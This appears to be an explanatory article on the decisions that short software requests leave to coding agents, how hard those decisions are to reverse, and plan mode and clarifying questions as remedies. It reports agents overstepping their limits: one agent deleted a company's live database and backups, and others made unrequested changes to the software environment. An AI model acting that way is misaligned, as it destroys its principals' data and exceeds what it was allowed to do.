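# When coding agents should ask: unstated decisions in delegated software tasks

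## What a short software request leaves open

A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a software task done. People direct it in ordinary language, much as they would write to a colleague. Its principal is the person or organisation it works for, whose wishes settle whatever the request leaves open. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It uses "principal" in nearly the same sense, for those whose instructions an AI model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act.

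*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, divides the agent's loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In practice, the agent searches the project, changes some files, runs the program or its tests, reads the error messages and repeats the process. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, it stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more context. Because the model makes that judgement, an agent that finds one plausible way to continue can do so without asking anyone.

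A coding agent often receives little information. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), who work at JetBrains, studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an agent inside the company's programming tools. The first message averaged 30.7 words and was the only one in just over half of the sessions. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) classified the contents of 718 opening requests from another collection of real sessions. They found that 88% contained a bug to fix or a feature to add and almost nothing else, perhaps a link or a date. The same was true of only 7% of the tasks in two standard benchmarks, the test sets developers use to compare agents. Even long requests can leave out important information. The users' requests averaged 1,427 characters, but only about 5% gave the behaviour the user wanted from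 a bug fix or the reason for wanting a new feature.

A request is underspecified when several materially different programs would satisfy it. Nearly every request is underspecified to some degree by that standard, so it is useful to know which differences people would mind.

### The bookings export

Suppose a company in New York rents out meeting rooms through its own website. Its manager types to a coding agent: "Email the accounts team a weekly export of our bookings." An export is a file of records copied from a database, usually as a table. Any programmer would understand the request, and the finished code might be fifty lines long, but it will contain many decisions that the manager did not make. Most of the consequential ones concern runtime, dependencies, migration and interface.

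The runtime decision is where the code runs and what starts it. The company already has a web process, a program that runs all day and answers visitors' browsers. Without adding any new infrastructure, the agent could put a timer in it that fires every Monday morning. But if the company runs two copies of the web process to handle traffic, both timers may fire and send the accounts team two emails. If the process is restarting at that minute, the team may get none. The agent could instead use a scheduled worker, a separate small program that the hosting provider starts at a set time. This avoids both problems, but somebody has to set it up, perhaps pay for it, and notice when it stops.

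Dependencies are the outside code and services that a program needs to work. To send an email, the agent can add a mail library, a free package that other programmers maintain and that the company must keep up to date. It can sign the company up for a paid delivery service, which is better at keeping email out of spam folders but handles customers' names. Or it can write the mail-sending code itself, which adds no dependency but leaves the company to maintain code it didn't ask for.

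A migration is a scripted change to the structure of a database that already holds data. The agent may want one here because it has to avoid sending the same booking twice, and it could do that by adding a column to the bookings table that records when each booking was sent. It then has to decide what to put in that column for existing bookings. If it leaves the column blank, the first Monday's email will contain every booking the company has ever taken. If it marks them all as sent, the accounts team will never receive them. The agent could also skip the column and export the bookings from the past seven days, but if a customer changes a booking in its second week, the accounts team will have only the original version.

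A short request can also leave open the interface, the form of a program's output that other programs rely on. The weekly file looks like something for people to read, but an accounts team is likely to load it into bookkeeping software that finds the amounts by column name. A wrong name makes the import fail visibly, but wrong figures under the right name, such as prices without tax where the software expects prices with tax, go straight into the books. People also come to rely on output that nobody promised them. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells a case from Lewis Binns, whose component in a system for measuring semiconductor wafers collected some data only for its own use. When he changed what it collected, other users complained because their programs had come to depend on that data. Even fixing a bug could cause problems for users who had already compensated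 for it.

### When a gap counts as a decision

Not everything missing from a request deserves attention. The manager did not say what to call the variables inside the code either. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, which presents a system that lists a model's assumptions next to the code it writes, gives a definition that separates the two cases. An implicit assumption is a proposition that meets three conditions:

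1. The prompt does not state it.
2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but would produce meaningfully different code.

Wu counts two programs as meaningfully different if their observable behavior differs on at least one input that the prompt does not rule out. A difference in variable names alone doesn't count, because it doesn't change how the program behaves.

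The time zone of the export meets all three conditions. The manager's ten-word request doesn't mention one, but the code needs one to turn each stored time into a date and decide where each week ends. If the programmer doesn't choose a time zone, the code uses the date function's default. Suppose the database stores times in UTC, the global reference time, and the export week ends at midnight on Sunday. A customer books a room at 8:30 p.m. New York time on Sunday, January 31, 2027, which is 1:30 a.m. on Monday, February 1, in UTC. An export in New York time puts the booking in the week just ending and dates it January, while an export in UTC puts it in the following week and dates it February. Both files are weekly exports of the company's bookings, but they give different totals for the month.

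"Unstated decision" is a plainer name for the same thing, a choice that the request does not make but the finished code embodies, and that could have gone another way. "Behaves differently" is best read broadly. A strict reading of Wu's test would exclude much of what falls under runtime and dependencies, since a free library and a paid service can deliver identical files, and the manager still cares whether there is a bill. Wu already applies the test this broadly. For example, Wu lists the choice of a fast lookup table over a slow scan among the assumptions in a seven-line function that finds two numbers with a given sum, though both methods can return the same pair. A principal can observe differences in cost, speed and upkeep, though sometimes only later.

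Wu counted 676 such decisions in the code for 180 small programming tasks. Each task had at least two, with a mean of 3.8, though the functions averaged under eleven lines. I would not rely heavily on the exact figure, because a language model drew up the list and two developers checked only a sixth of it, from 30 tasks whose prompts Wu had written to be ambiguous.

The tasks are also self-contained functions, so they rarely raise questions about runtimes or existing databases. A change to a working system can involve more unstated decisions.

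### Facts in the project and preferences of the principal

An agent can fill some of these gaps by looking. *Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)*, a revision to the instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, separates "discoverable facts" from "preferences/tradeoffs". The instructions apply in plan mode, where the agent may read and ask questions but not edit until the principal approves a plan. For a fact, the agent must first search the likely places, such as configuration files and database schemas. It may ask only if several candidates remain plausible, it found nothing, or the ambiguity is about the product's purpose. For a preference, it should ask early, offer two to four options and recommend one. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* also distinguishes gaps an agent can research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle, and treats telling them apart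 as the hard part.

The bookings export has gaps of both sorts under every head:

| Decision | What the agent can find by reading the project | What depends on the principal's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Whether a scheduled worker already exists | Whether a new one is worth running and watching |
| Dependencies | Whether the project already uses a mail library or service | Whether to pay a service and let it handle customers' data |
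| Migration | How the bookings table is laid out, and whether anything in it already records exports | Whether the accounts team should receive the old bookings |
| Interface | The time zone of stored times, and the column names in any earlier export | Which time zone the weekly and monthly totals should follow |

The boundary is less clear than it looks in the table. An existing export in New York time is a fact about the project and good evidence of what the company prefers, but the accounts team may have been correcting it by hand for years. Other facts, such as the column names the bookkeeping software requires, are not in the project's code, and the manager may have to ask a colleague for them.

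Preferences can also be hard to elicit because people often cannot put them into words. Shaw distinguishes this tacit context, which nobody has documented, from implicit context, which someone could in principle infer from other information. Thariq Shihipar, in Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), describes a similar category from the user's side, things so obvious that he would never write them down but would recognise on sight. A manager who has no answer to "which time zone?" may immediately notice the wrong one in a sample file.

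Many omissions don't call for a question. Askell and Carlsmith say a model should attend to "background desiderata", the standards a user holds without mentioning them. Their example is that the user probably does not want the code to switch to another programming language. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, explains that authors leave out what they expect any reader to infer, which does no harm as long as author and reader share the same background. An employee of five years would know that the company closes its books on New York time, but an agent that has just opened the project knows this only if somebody wrote it down.

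### Why a wrong choice can pass its tests

Programmers check code with tests, short programs that run it on known inputs and compare the result with an expected one. But somebody has to supply the expected result. If the agent has assumed UTC and writes its own test, it will set February 1 as the expected date for the January 31 booking, and the code will pass. Wu calls such code "working-but-wrong".

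Experiments show that passing tests can be weak evidence that code is correct when an agent wrote both. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a model writes tests along with its code and revises both. Most of the system's failures were cases in which the code passed the model's tests but failed the project's own, which the model had not seen. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents extend a program stage by stage. Within the same task and stage, the code met the hidden tests for the new feature 52.9% of the time when the agent's own tests passed at the end of the stage, and 47.9% of the time when they failed. Those hidden tests checked behaviour that the task description had asked for, whereas an unstated decision leaves the agent with no description to base a test on.

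Tests written by other people don't reliably solve this problem, because they reflect their authors' own unstated decisions. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) shows that tests can accept a change that breaks a requirement they do not check, and can reject a sound one. In an example from OpenAI's audit of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a task asked for type hints to appear in diagrams, but the tests tried to import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned. A program that drew the diagrams perfectly without that helper would fail. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently and found material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Any experiment that scores agents by hidden tests therefore records some reasonable choices as failures because they differ from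 the test author's.

Traditionally, a team writes down requirements, turns them into a design and then writes code. Wu points out that each of these translations is a chance to notice an ambiguity and resolve it. For the bookings export, an analyst gathering requirements would probably have asked the accounts team for a sample of the file they wanted, and a designer drawing the new column would have had to decide what to put in the old rows. When an agent goes from the request to running code in one step, those chances are lost and the model makes the decisions itself. Shaw objects that this skips checking whether the specification, written in terms a machine can satisfy, accurately captures what people need.

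The older process did not always catch the error either. Shaw's own example, which Nancy Leveson published forty years ago, is a chemical reactor. The written requirement read, "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. Neither group knew there was anything to ask. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, the program left it open, and the reactor overheated.

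A coding agent needs a policy for the decisions its principal did not make, and people have proposed four. One is to ask about them before writing any code, while changing course still takes little work. Another is to make the choices and report them as stated assumptions, so that the principal can correct a finished program instead of answering questions about one that doesn't exist yet. A third is to ask only when the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify the interruption. The last is to settle recurring choices in advance through standing instructions, written rules that the agent reads at the start of every task.

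## What agents choose when nobody tells them, and how hard it is to undo

Agents already make most of the technical decisions in the work people hand them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, the people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

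To produce those figures, Anthropic had a language model list the meaningful decisions in each transcript. The model classified each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run, what language to write in), then attributed it to the user or to Claude.

Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. But "how" includes choices as broad as the programming language, which largely determines where a program can run, which libraries it can use and who at the company can repair it. In the bookings export, the choice between a timer and a scheduled worker could count as an approach or as a detail of the code, but it affects the manager either way.

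The classifier probably misses some of the agent's decisions too, because it works from the transcript. For example, an agent may accept a date function's default time zone without mentioning it. People can't easily check the list, because many sessions are too long and complex to label reliably by hand. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where a script may start the agent and nobody may be there to answer a question. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity.

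The study also rated how well each user understood the task, as distinct from how well they could program. An accountant who has never used Python but tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules to enforce counts as an expert. A typical prompt from an expert led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Anthropic could verify success, for instance from passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and 28% to 33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. One reading is that experts state the few decisions only they can make and leave the rest to the agent. The figures can't confirm this, because giving precise directions was itself one of the grounds for a high rating.

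### The tools agents reach for

Amplifying, a company that advises the makers of developer tools, has run several tests of what agents choose when a request doesn't specify a tool. In the first test, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 100 prompts that named no tools, such as "add user authentication" and "i need a database, what should i use". They spread the prompts over four newly started projects. Repeated runs with three models produced 2,430 responses, of which 2,073 contained a clear first choice.

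The agent's most common choice was to write the feature itself instead of using an existing tool, which it did in 252 cases (12%). It wrote custom code in 12 of the 20 categories, but this was the top choice in only three: feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off), authentication and, by a narrow margin, real-time updates. In other categories, the agent nearly always picked the same product. It chose Stripe for 91% of payment requests and GitHub Actions for 94% of requests to automate testing and deployment.

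Some of these preferences changed abruptly from one model to the next. One project, built with the JavaScript website framework Next.js, needed a library to read from and write to its database. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma 79% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6, given the same project and prompts, chose a newer library, Drizzle, every time. A company that switched models between two projects could therefore end up maintaining both libraries without anyone having compared them. Ong and Vikati point out that they cannot tell whether a model favours a tool because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data.

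Claude Code responded with clarifying questions instead of a clear choice 136 times, about 6% of all responses. It most often held off choosing on feature flags and background jobs (tasks a program runs outside its normal handling of visitors). Before setting up background jobs, for example, it asked how many to expect and whether they had to survive a restart. The same questions would help with the bookings export.

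In July 2026, Ong and Vikati ran the same prompts on two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and reported the results in *What Fable Actually Chooses*. Custom code made up about 21% of each model's choices, up from 11% for Sonnet 4.5. On the 248 prompts that both models answered, they agreed 95% of the time on whether to build or use an existing tool, but only 80% of the time on the exact choice. Fable 5 chose Drizzle over Prisma 13 to 1, while Opus 4.8 still sometimes chose Prisma.

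Fable 5 occasionally explained why it had built something itself. In one project, it wrote its own login system because the service it would otherwise have used "needs an account and API keys only you can create". It chose the option it could finish without help. The user might have been willing to spend two minutes opening the account, but Fable 5 would have had to ask to find out.

The rest of the project also had a strong influence. These were Fable 5's most frequent choices in two of the test projects for work that the bookings export would involve:

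| What the code needs | Next.js project | Python project |
|---|---|---|
| Sending email | Resend, an outside delivery service (86%) | Its own code for the standard mail protocol (60%) |
| Running background jobs | Inngest, an outside job service (67%) | ARQ, a job-queue library (45%) |
| Reading and writing the database | Drizzle (93%) | SQLAlchemy (73%) |
| Hosting | Vercel (100%) | A Docker container, which most hosts can run (43%) |

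Each percentage is based on at most 15 responses, so the smaller leads are weak evidence of a preference. The email row shows how one decision can determine another. Hosts such as Vercel start a program's code when a request arrives and stop it afterwards. This makes it impractical to keep a connection to a mail server open, so the agent chose a delivery service instead. If the meeting-room company had built its site in Next.js years ago, that choice could now determine whether an outside firm receives its customers' names.

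Agents from other companies tend to make different choices. Amplifying found that OpenAI's Dots favoured OpenAI's own platform when building apps, and that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 chose differently depending on whether they were asked the same questions in English or Chinese. In Amplifying's latest comparison, from October 2026, Dots and Meta's Muse received the same request for an app but ended up with different runtimes. Dots published its app on OpenAI's hosting service, while Muse built its app on a local server and then tried to open a tunnel so that other people could reach it.

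### Protections and packages nobody mentioned

A request for a login page can describe the feature completely and still leave out how many wrong passwords to allow. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested how agents handle such omissions. They had Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, build a web application from six prompts given in sequence. The prompts specified features such as logins, file uploads and an admin area but left the security methods open. Each agent built the application three times in each of two frameworks, for 12 sessions in all.

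The researchers then ran 33 exploit tests on the finished code, 25 for stated requirements and 8 for protections that nobody had requested. None of the 12 applications limited repeated login attempts or sent the browser security headers that the tests looked for, and only three rejected a one-letter password. All 12 did prevent strangers from discovering which email addresses had accounts, although nobody had requested that protection.

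The framework made more difference than the agent. On the tests of stated requirements, both agents scored at least 92% with FastAPI, a Python framework, and around 74% with Next.js. About half of that gap came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically. Five standard code scanners found no problems in any of the sessions, so a company that relied on scanners would not have learned that its login page accepted unlimited guesses. These models are old, and three runs per combination are too few for fine comparisons. But Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a separate experiment with a similar result. Claude, Codex and Gemini each built a browser game from a specification with no security guidance. The starting code had no known issues, and the three finished versions had between six and eight.

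An agent can also add a library that duplicates one the project already has, or that breaks a company rule about which publishers to trust, while every test still passes. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, therefore argue that evaluators should judge an agent's choice of packages separately from whether its code works. They propose tasks with and without a written dependency policy, to distinguish agents that can follow a rule from agents that choose well without one. Some tasks would have a suitable package already installed, and the agent would lose marks for adding another.

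One study examined 117,062 dependency changes in code that agents and people had submitted to popular open-source projects. When adding or updating a package, agents chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. When agents chose a vulnerable version, a safe one was already available 87% of the time. The comparison with people is loose because the two groups may have been doing different work, but the agents still made avoidable choices that tests wouldn't catch.

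Agents treat existing interfaces more carefully. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents narrow jobs in real projects, such as completing one function, moving it to another file or running it, and recorded what else they changed. The agents altered the function's signature, which sets out the inputs it accepts, in under 5% of cases, and Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, never did. Unnecessary changes to the computer's software environment were far more common. When the job was only to run or test a function, the rate reached 53% for OpenHands, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 28% for Claude Code.

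That 53% includes changed system settings and switched code versions as well as newly installed packages, so the rate for installs alone is unknown. A language model judged these cases, though it agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of a sample. The models are from 2025, but the effect of the software around them may last longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the environment in 53% of these jobs inside OpenHands but in 11% inside another agent framework, smolagents. The low signature rate shows only that agents leave an existing interface alone. It doesn't measure what they will design when no interface exists yet, as with the bookings file.

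### Undoing a runtime

Programmers keep their code in a version control system, which can restore yesterday's files in seconds. An agent's choice is easy to undo if it affected only those files. It is harder to undo if it affected something outside them, such as stored data, an account with a supplier or another team's program, or if a lot of later code depends on it.

Moving the bookings export from a timer in the web process to a scheduled worker should be easy, because only the code that starts the export has to change. A program is harder to move if it relies on features of the place where it runs. In the July test, Fable 5 often sped up an application by caching recent results in the memory of a single process. If the company later runs two copies of that process, each will have its own memory, and visitors may see different answers depending on which copy they reach. Fable 5 left a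 note with each of the 16 caches it wrote, naming the later replacement as Redis, a separate data store that several processes can share. Across all categories, about a third of its custom builds named a product to switch to. These notes state assumptions, but they help only if somebody reads them before adding a second process.

Changing the programming language means rewriting the program. Agents can now do that cheaply, but a rewrite can lose decisions that were recorded only in the old code. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 translate 12 features of a shopping-mall management system to C# from Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. The engineer who maintained the system had already catalogued 331 business rules and database operations in the old code. The agent finished all 12 features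 in about an hour for $50. It reproduced 70% of the catalogued rules and operations, from 92% in the simplest features to 47% in the most complex.

Of the 100 items the agent failed to carry over correctly, 94 were missing or left unconnected to the rest of the program, and only six were implemented incorrectly. The agent generally kept rules that the old code expressed as explicit checks, but it dropped rules that depended on an optional parameter, on a setting the program loaded at startup, or on code attached to events in an on-screen form. For example, a startup setting stopped the old program from deleting certain meter categories, and the new program lost that rule.

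The purchase-request feature had a more serious omission. When the relevant setting was on, the old program saved a request, emailed the managers who had to approve it, and held it until they did. The new program saved the request but never sent the email, so a purchase could go ahead without approval.

The agent had access to the old code throughout, so these rules were what Codex's plan-mode instructions call discoverable facts. It worked in a single pass with no human feedback, and a newer model or a second pass might well recover many of them. Even so, Alves and colleagues could count the losses only because somebody who knew the old system had spent time listing what it did. Any plan to have an agent rewrite the code later needs to allow for that work.

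### Undoing a dependency

How hard it is to replace a library depends mostly on how many places in the code use it. Replacing a mail library that one function calls is a small job, especially if the agent has kept that call separate. In one of the July projects, Fable 5 wrote its own error reporting and arranged it so that a single line could redirect the reports to a commercial service. A database library such as Prisma or Drizzle is much harder to replace, because nearly every feature reads or writes data through it. Someone has to rewrite all of those queries and check that each one still returns the same records.

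Versions can be difficult to change too. By convention, maintainers raise a package's major version number when they make changes that may break programs using it. Singla and colleagues found that 36.8% of the vulnerable versions chosen by agents needed an upgrade to a new major version to reach a safe release, compared with 12.9% of those chosen by people. In those cases, a security fix that should have taken minutes may also require changes to the company's own code.

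Some dependency choices affect how data is stored. In the April security test, Claude Code always protected passwords with the bcrypt package, and Codex used functions built into the programming language. A reviewer could accept either, but both methods scramble passwords irreversibly, so a company that changes its mind cannot simply convert the old records. It usually has to support both methods for a while and update each customer's record at the next login. The records of customers who never return stay in the old format indefinitely. An outside service creates a similar problem, because the company can close its account but cannot be certain of retrieving every customer name it has sent.

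### Undoing a change to stored data

Adding an empty column to the bookings table is one of the safer migrations, since the company can remove it without losing anything that was there before. Deleting a column or overwriting its values is harder to undo, because restoring the old code does not bring back the old values. They have to come from a backup, and restoring the whole database from last night's backup also discards every booking customers have made since.

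Sometimes a company can convert the data back instead, but only if the change kept all the information. Suppose an agent decides to store booking times in New York time instead of UTC, without recording the offset between them. When the clocks go back each autumn, the hour between 1 and 2 a.m. happens twice. A booking stored as 1:30 that morning could belong to either hour, so a script can't reliably convert it back to UTC.

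A new program can damage data without running a migration. In the shopping-mall study, one feature was supposed to check whether a device already had a record before saving its details. The agent left out the check, so the program created a duplicate each time. A developer could correct the code in a few minutes, but would still have to find the duplicates and decide which to keep, and that job grows for as long as the mistake goes unnoticed. The bookings export could make a mistake that nobody can reverse, because the manager can't unsend the first Monday's email once it has gone out with every old booking in it.

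The best-documented loss occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, whose software handles reservations and payments for car-rental companies. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor deleted the company's live database and all the backups in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

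TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS kept its backups on the same storage volume as its live data, which made recovery much harder. The hosting company, Railway, let a single command erase the whole volume without confirmation, and the agent's credentials were broad enough to send it. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. A report in the AI Incident Database (2026) says that Railway's help eventually led to a "happy ending".

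If a recent copy had been stored elsewhere, the same command would have caused a much shorter interruption. An agent therefore can't tell from a database command alone how hard it will be to undo. It also has to know whether a separate backup exists and how old it is, which it can often check. It may not be able to find out whether the company could tolerate losing a day's bookings.

### Undoing an interface

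If only the project's own code uses an interface, an agent can change the interface and the code that uses it together, but it still has to find all of that code. In a study by Do and colleagues, agents asked to move a function to another file and update every reference to it sometimes missed files that used the function. A project's tests may catch that kind of error quickly, because the program stops working.

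A choice is harder to undo when people outside the project rely on it. Suppose the agent labels a column in the bookings file "total", and the accounts team sets up its software to import that column. Six weeks later the manager learns that the figures leave out tax. The agent could correct the calculation in a minute, but then "total" would mean one thing in the first six files and another in the seventh. If the accounts team has been adding the tax itself, it would now add it twice. The careful approach is to add a second column with a clearer name, tell everyone who uses the file, and remove the first column only after they have all switched.

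Faster coding does little to shorten that process, because most of the time is spent finding people and waiting for them. The company may not know who they are until they complain, as Lewis Binns found. Unlike most of these decisions, an interface takes almost no effort to change on the day the agent creates it but becomes harder to change with every person who starts using it, even if nobody touches the code.

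### Later work built on an early choice

Even a choice that stays inside the code gets harder to undo as the program grows. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed around this problem. An agent builds a program to a short specification, then extends its own code to meet a new specification at each later stage, for three to eight stages in total. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design.

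In one of the 36 problems, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool has to handle only Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by the structure of the code instead of its text, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that writes Python's rules directly into the search code at the first stage will have to rewrite it at the second and again at the fifth. If it gives each language a separate, replaceable component, it can add the others much more easily. Both designs satisfy the first specification, and the agent can't tell from it that more languages are coming.

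None of the 15 models tested completed a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. This is a strict standard because each stage repeats the tests from all earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. If only the tests for the current stage are counted, GPT 5.5's figure rises to 28.1%. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last.

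The researchers also measured how the code's structure changed. They gave each function a weight based on the number of separate paths through it and its length:

weight = number of paths × √(lines of code)

"Structural erosion" is the share of a program's weight in functions with more than ten paths. It rises when an agent keeps adding special cases to a function that is already complicated. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent repeated nearly the same code for each of seven options. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-written projects. It also rose about five times as fast in the agents' runs.

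These measurements don't isolate the effect of the first design. Code can deteriorate because the agent started with a poor structure or because it made careless additions to a good one. To separate these causes, researchers would have to start agents from different designs and give them the same later stages. The search tool illustrates how an early choice can force rewrites, but Orlanski and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

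When told to write a plan before any code, three of the models produced cleaner programs at the start, with GPT 5.5's average erosion falling from 0.49 to 0.29. But the code generally still deteriorated at about the same rate as without a plan, and the share of stages that passed every test fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The agents planned from the current specification alone and had nobody to ask what the tool might need to do next.

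## The case for asking before any code is written

At the start, someone who knew what the search tool was for could have taken a few seconds to tell those agents that it would eventually have to handle six languages. By the fifth stage, telling them would have been much less useful, because they had already written the code that the information should have influenced.

The main argument for asking first is that a decision is easier to change before an agent has written code based on it. Changing it later means changing the code, and perhaps stored data or another team's software as well. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic adds that a small change to a specification can lead to a drastically different program, and that an agent may have difficulty backing out of work it has already done.

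Fast coding weakens part of this argument. If an agent can rewrite fifty lines in a minute, a wrong guess about them does little harm until the program touches real data or someone relies on it. The manager could decide what to do with the old bookings at any time before the first Monday. But the manager is thinking about the export now and may not be on Friday. Answers also affect one another. If the accounts team wants to hear about bookings that change later, the agent may need a new column in the database, and the rest is easier to design if the agent knows that first.

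Some preferences are also known only to the principal. A more capable model may write a better export, but it can't work out through programming skill alone whether the accounts team wants five years of old bookings. Shihipar says Claude Fable 5 is the first model whose work is limited by his own ability to clarify what he wants. That is one employee's impression of his company's product, but it is to be expected, because as agents make fewer coding mistakes, missing information should account for more of the remaining problems.

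Finally, people cannot correct a decision they never see. The manager doesn't read code, and a file with the wrong monthly totals looks much like one with the right totals. This is a stronger argument against silent choices than against stated assumptions, which also make the decision visible. But the manager can leave a report of those assumptions unread, whereas an agent that asks a question waits for the answer.

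### How Anthropic trains Claude to pause

Anthropic says it builds training scenarios that put Claude in ambiguous situations, then rewards Claude for pausing instead of assuming, so that it pauses more often. The company also trains Claude on its constitution. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic called the constitution a crucial part of training but acknowledged that the model may not always live up to it.

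In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith prefer "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" to "unilateral intervention". Their example is an agent that discovers mid-task that its operator is running a massive financial fraud. Anthropic quotes this passage as favouring those options over acting on assumptions, but whether Claude should alert the authorities on its own initiative is a very different question from which time zone it should use.

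Other parts of the constitution apply more directly. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to "ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity". They also list asking more questions than a simple task needs among the behaviours that make Claude annoying and less useful. Under this guidance, Claude should ask the manager about the old bookings but not about the file's name.

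They also say that Claude should raise concerns before starting a task, just as a surgeon with doubts about an operation should decline to perform it rather than stop partway through. An incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. For example, a database migration that stops halfway may leave data that neither the old program nor the new one can read.

Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often, and cites this as evidence that the training has had an effect. But complex tasks give any agent more to ask about, so it is hard to know how much the training contributed without a comparison model that lacked it.

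Product settings can also work against the training. In recent versions of Claude Code, terminal and VS Code sessions start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve them. Anthropic says auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or an installed skill explicitly relies on them. Users who want the agent to ask first may therefore have to tell it to.

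### Plan mode, step by step

The simplest way to do that is to switch on plan mode. In Claude Code, the process has five steps:

1. The user types `/plan` before a request, or presses Shift+Tab until plan mode is on.
2. The agent reads files and runs commands to learn how the project works. It can write to a separate plan file but cannot edit the program.
3. It asks the user about anything it still needs to know.
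4. It presents a plan, which the user can open in a text editor and change directly.
5. The user approves the plan or says what is wrong with it. Approval ends plan mode, and the agent starts editing.

Ronacher (2025), a software developer, published some of the instructions that Claude Code sends the model at the start of this process. They forbid changes to the system, even if an earlier instruction allowed them. In the first phase, the model is to understand the user's request "by reading through code and asking them questions". Claude Code also blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to skip all permission checks.

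Anthropic introduced plan mode partly because users stop paying attention to repeated requests to approve single actions. With a plan, users can judge the overall strategy once, and the company finds that this is where they most want a say.

Codex follows much the same sequence. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends its plan mode for work that is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. In one revision of the mode's instructions, OpenAI added a step where Codex shows a short summary of its approach and waits for the user's approval before drafting the full plan. The user can then catch a wrong direction by reading a few lines.

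Other companies have adopted the design. GitHub (2026) added plan mode to the command-line version of its Copilot agent in January, describing it as one of users' most requested features. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a tool that lets Google's agent offer the user options during its research. According to *Plan Mode*, xAI's agent can enter the mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous, which should help users who don't realise their request leaves anything open.

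None of this is worth the trouble for a small change. Anthropic's *Best practices* acknowledges that planning adds overhead and suggests a test: "If you could describe the diff in one sentence, skip the plan." A diff is the list of lines that a change adds and removes, so the test depends on the size of the change. The manager's request is one short sentence, but a sentence describing the diff would have to cover a scheduled program, a database query, a file format and an email.

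Shihipar warns that some unknowns appear only deep in the implementation, no matter how much planning came before. In Claude Code, the first option normally listed for approving a plan puts the agent into auto mode, so the agent is likely to settle any later questions by itself.

### Questions that are easy to answer

Claude Code has a tool for asking the user clarifying questions. Each call can include one to four questions with two to four options each, and the application can let the user type a different answer. The agent waits indefinitely for the answers. Subagents, which work on one part of the job and report back to the main agent, can't use the tool, so they have to guess or leave the question for the main agent to ask.

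The tool determines the form of a question but not which questions are worth asking. For that, people write interview instructions. A detailed set comes from the security company Trail of Bits, as a skill, a file of instructions that a user can install and the agent can load when it is relevant. Trail of Bits' *Ask Questions If Underspecified* has the agent look at the project and then check whether it knows six things:

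- what should change and what should stay the same
- what would count as finished
- which files, components and users are affected
- what constraints apply, such as compatibility, speed or permitted dependencies
- which language versions and operating system the code must run on
- whether the change is safe and reversible, especially if it migrates data

If any of these is unclear, the agent asks one to five questions, favouring those that rule out whole branches of work. It numbers the questions, gives lettered options and marks the one it recommends, so the user can reply "1b 2a" or simply "defaults". Until it has the essential answers, it may keep reading but may not edit files or write a detailed plan that depends on them. If the user tells it to go ahead without answering, it lists its assumptions and waits for the user to confirm or correct them. Once it has the answers, it restates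 the requirements in one to three sentences and begins.

Trail of Bits also says the agent shouldn't use the skill if the request is already clear, or if a quick and harmless look at the project would supply the missing details. It advises against asking an open-ended question when offering two or three options would be faster.

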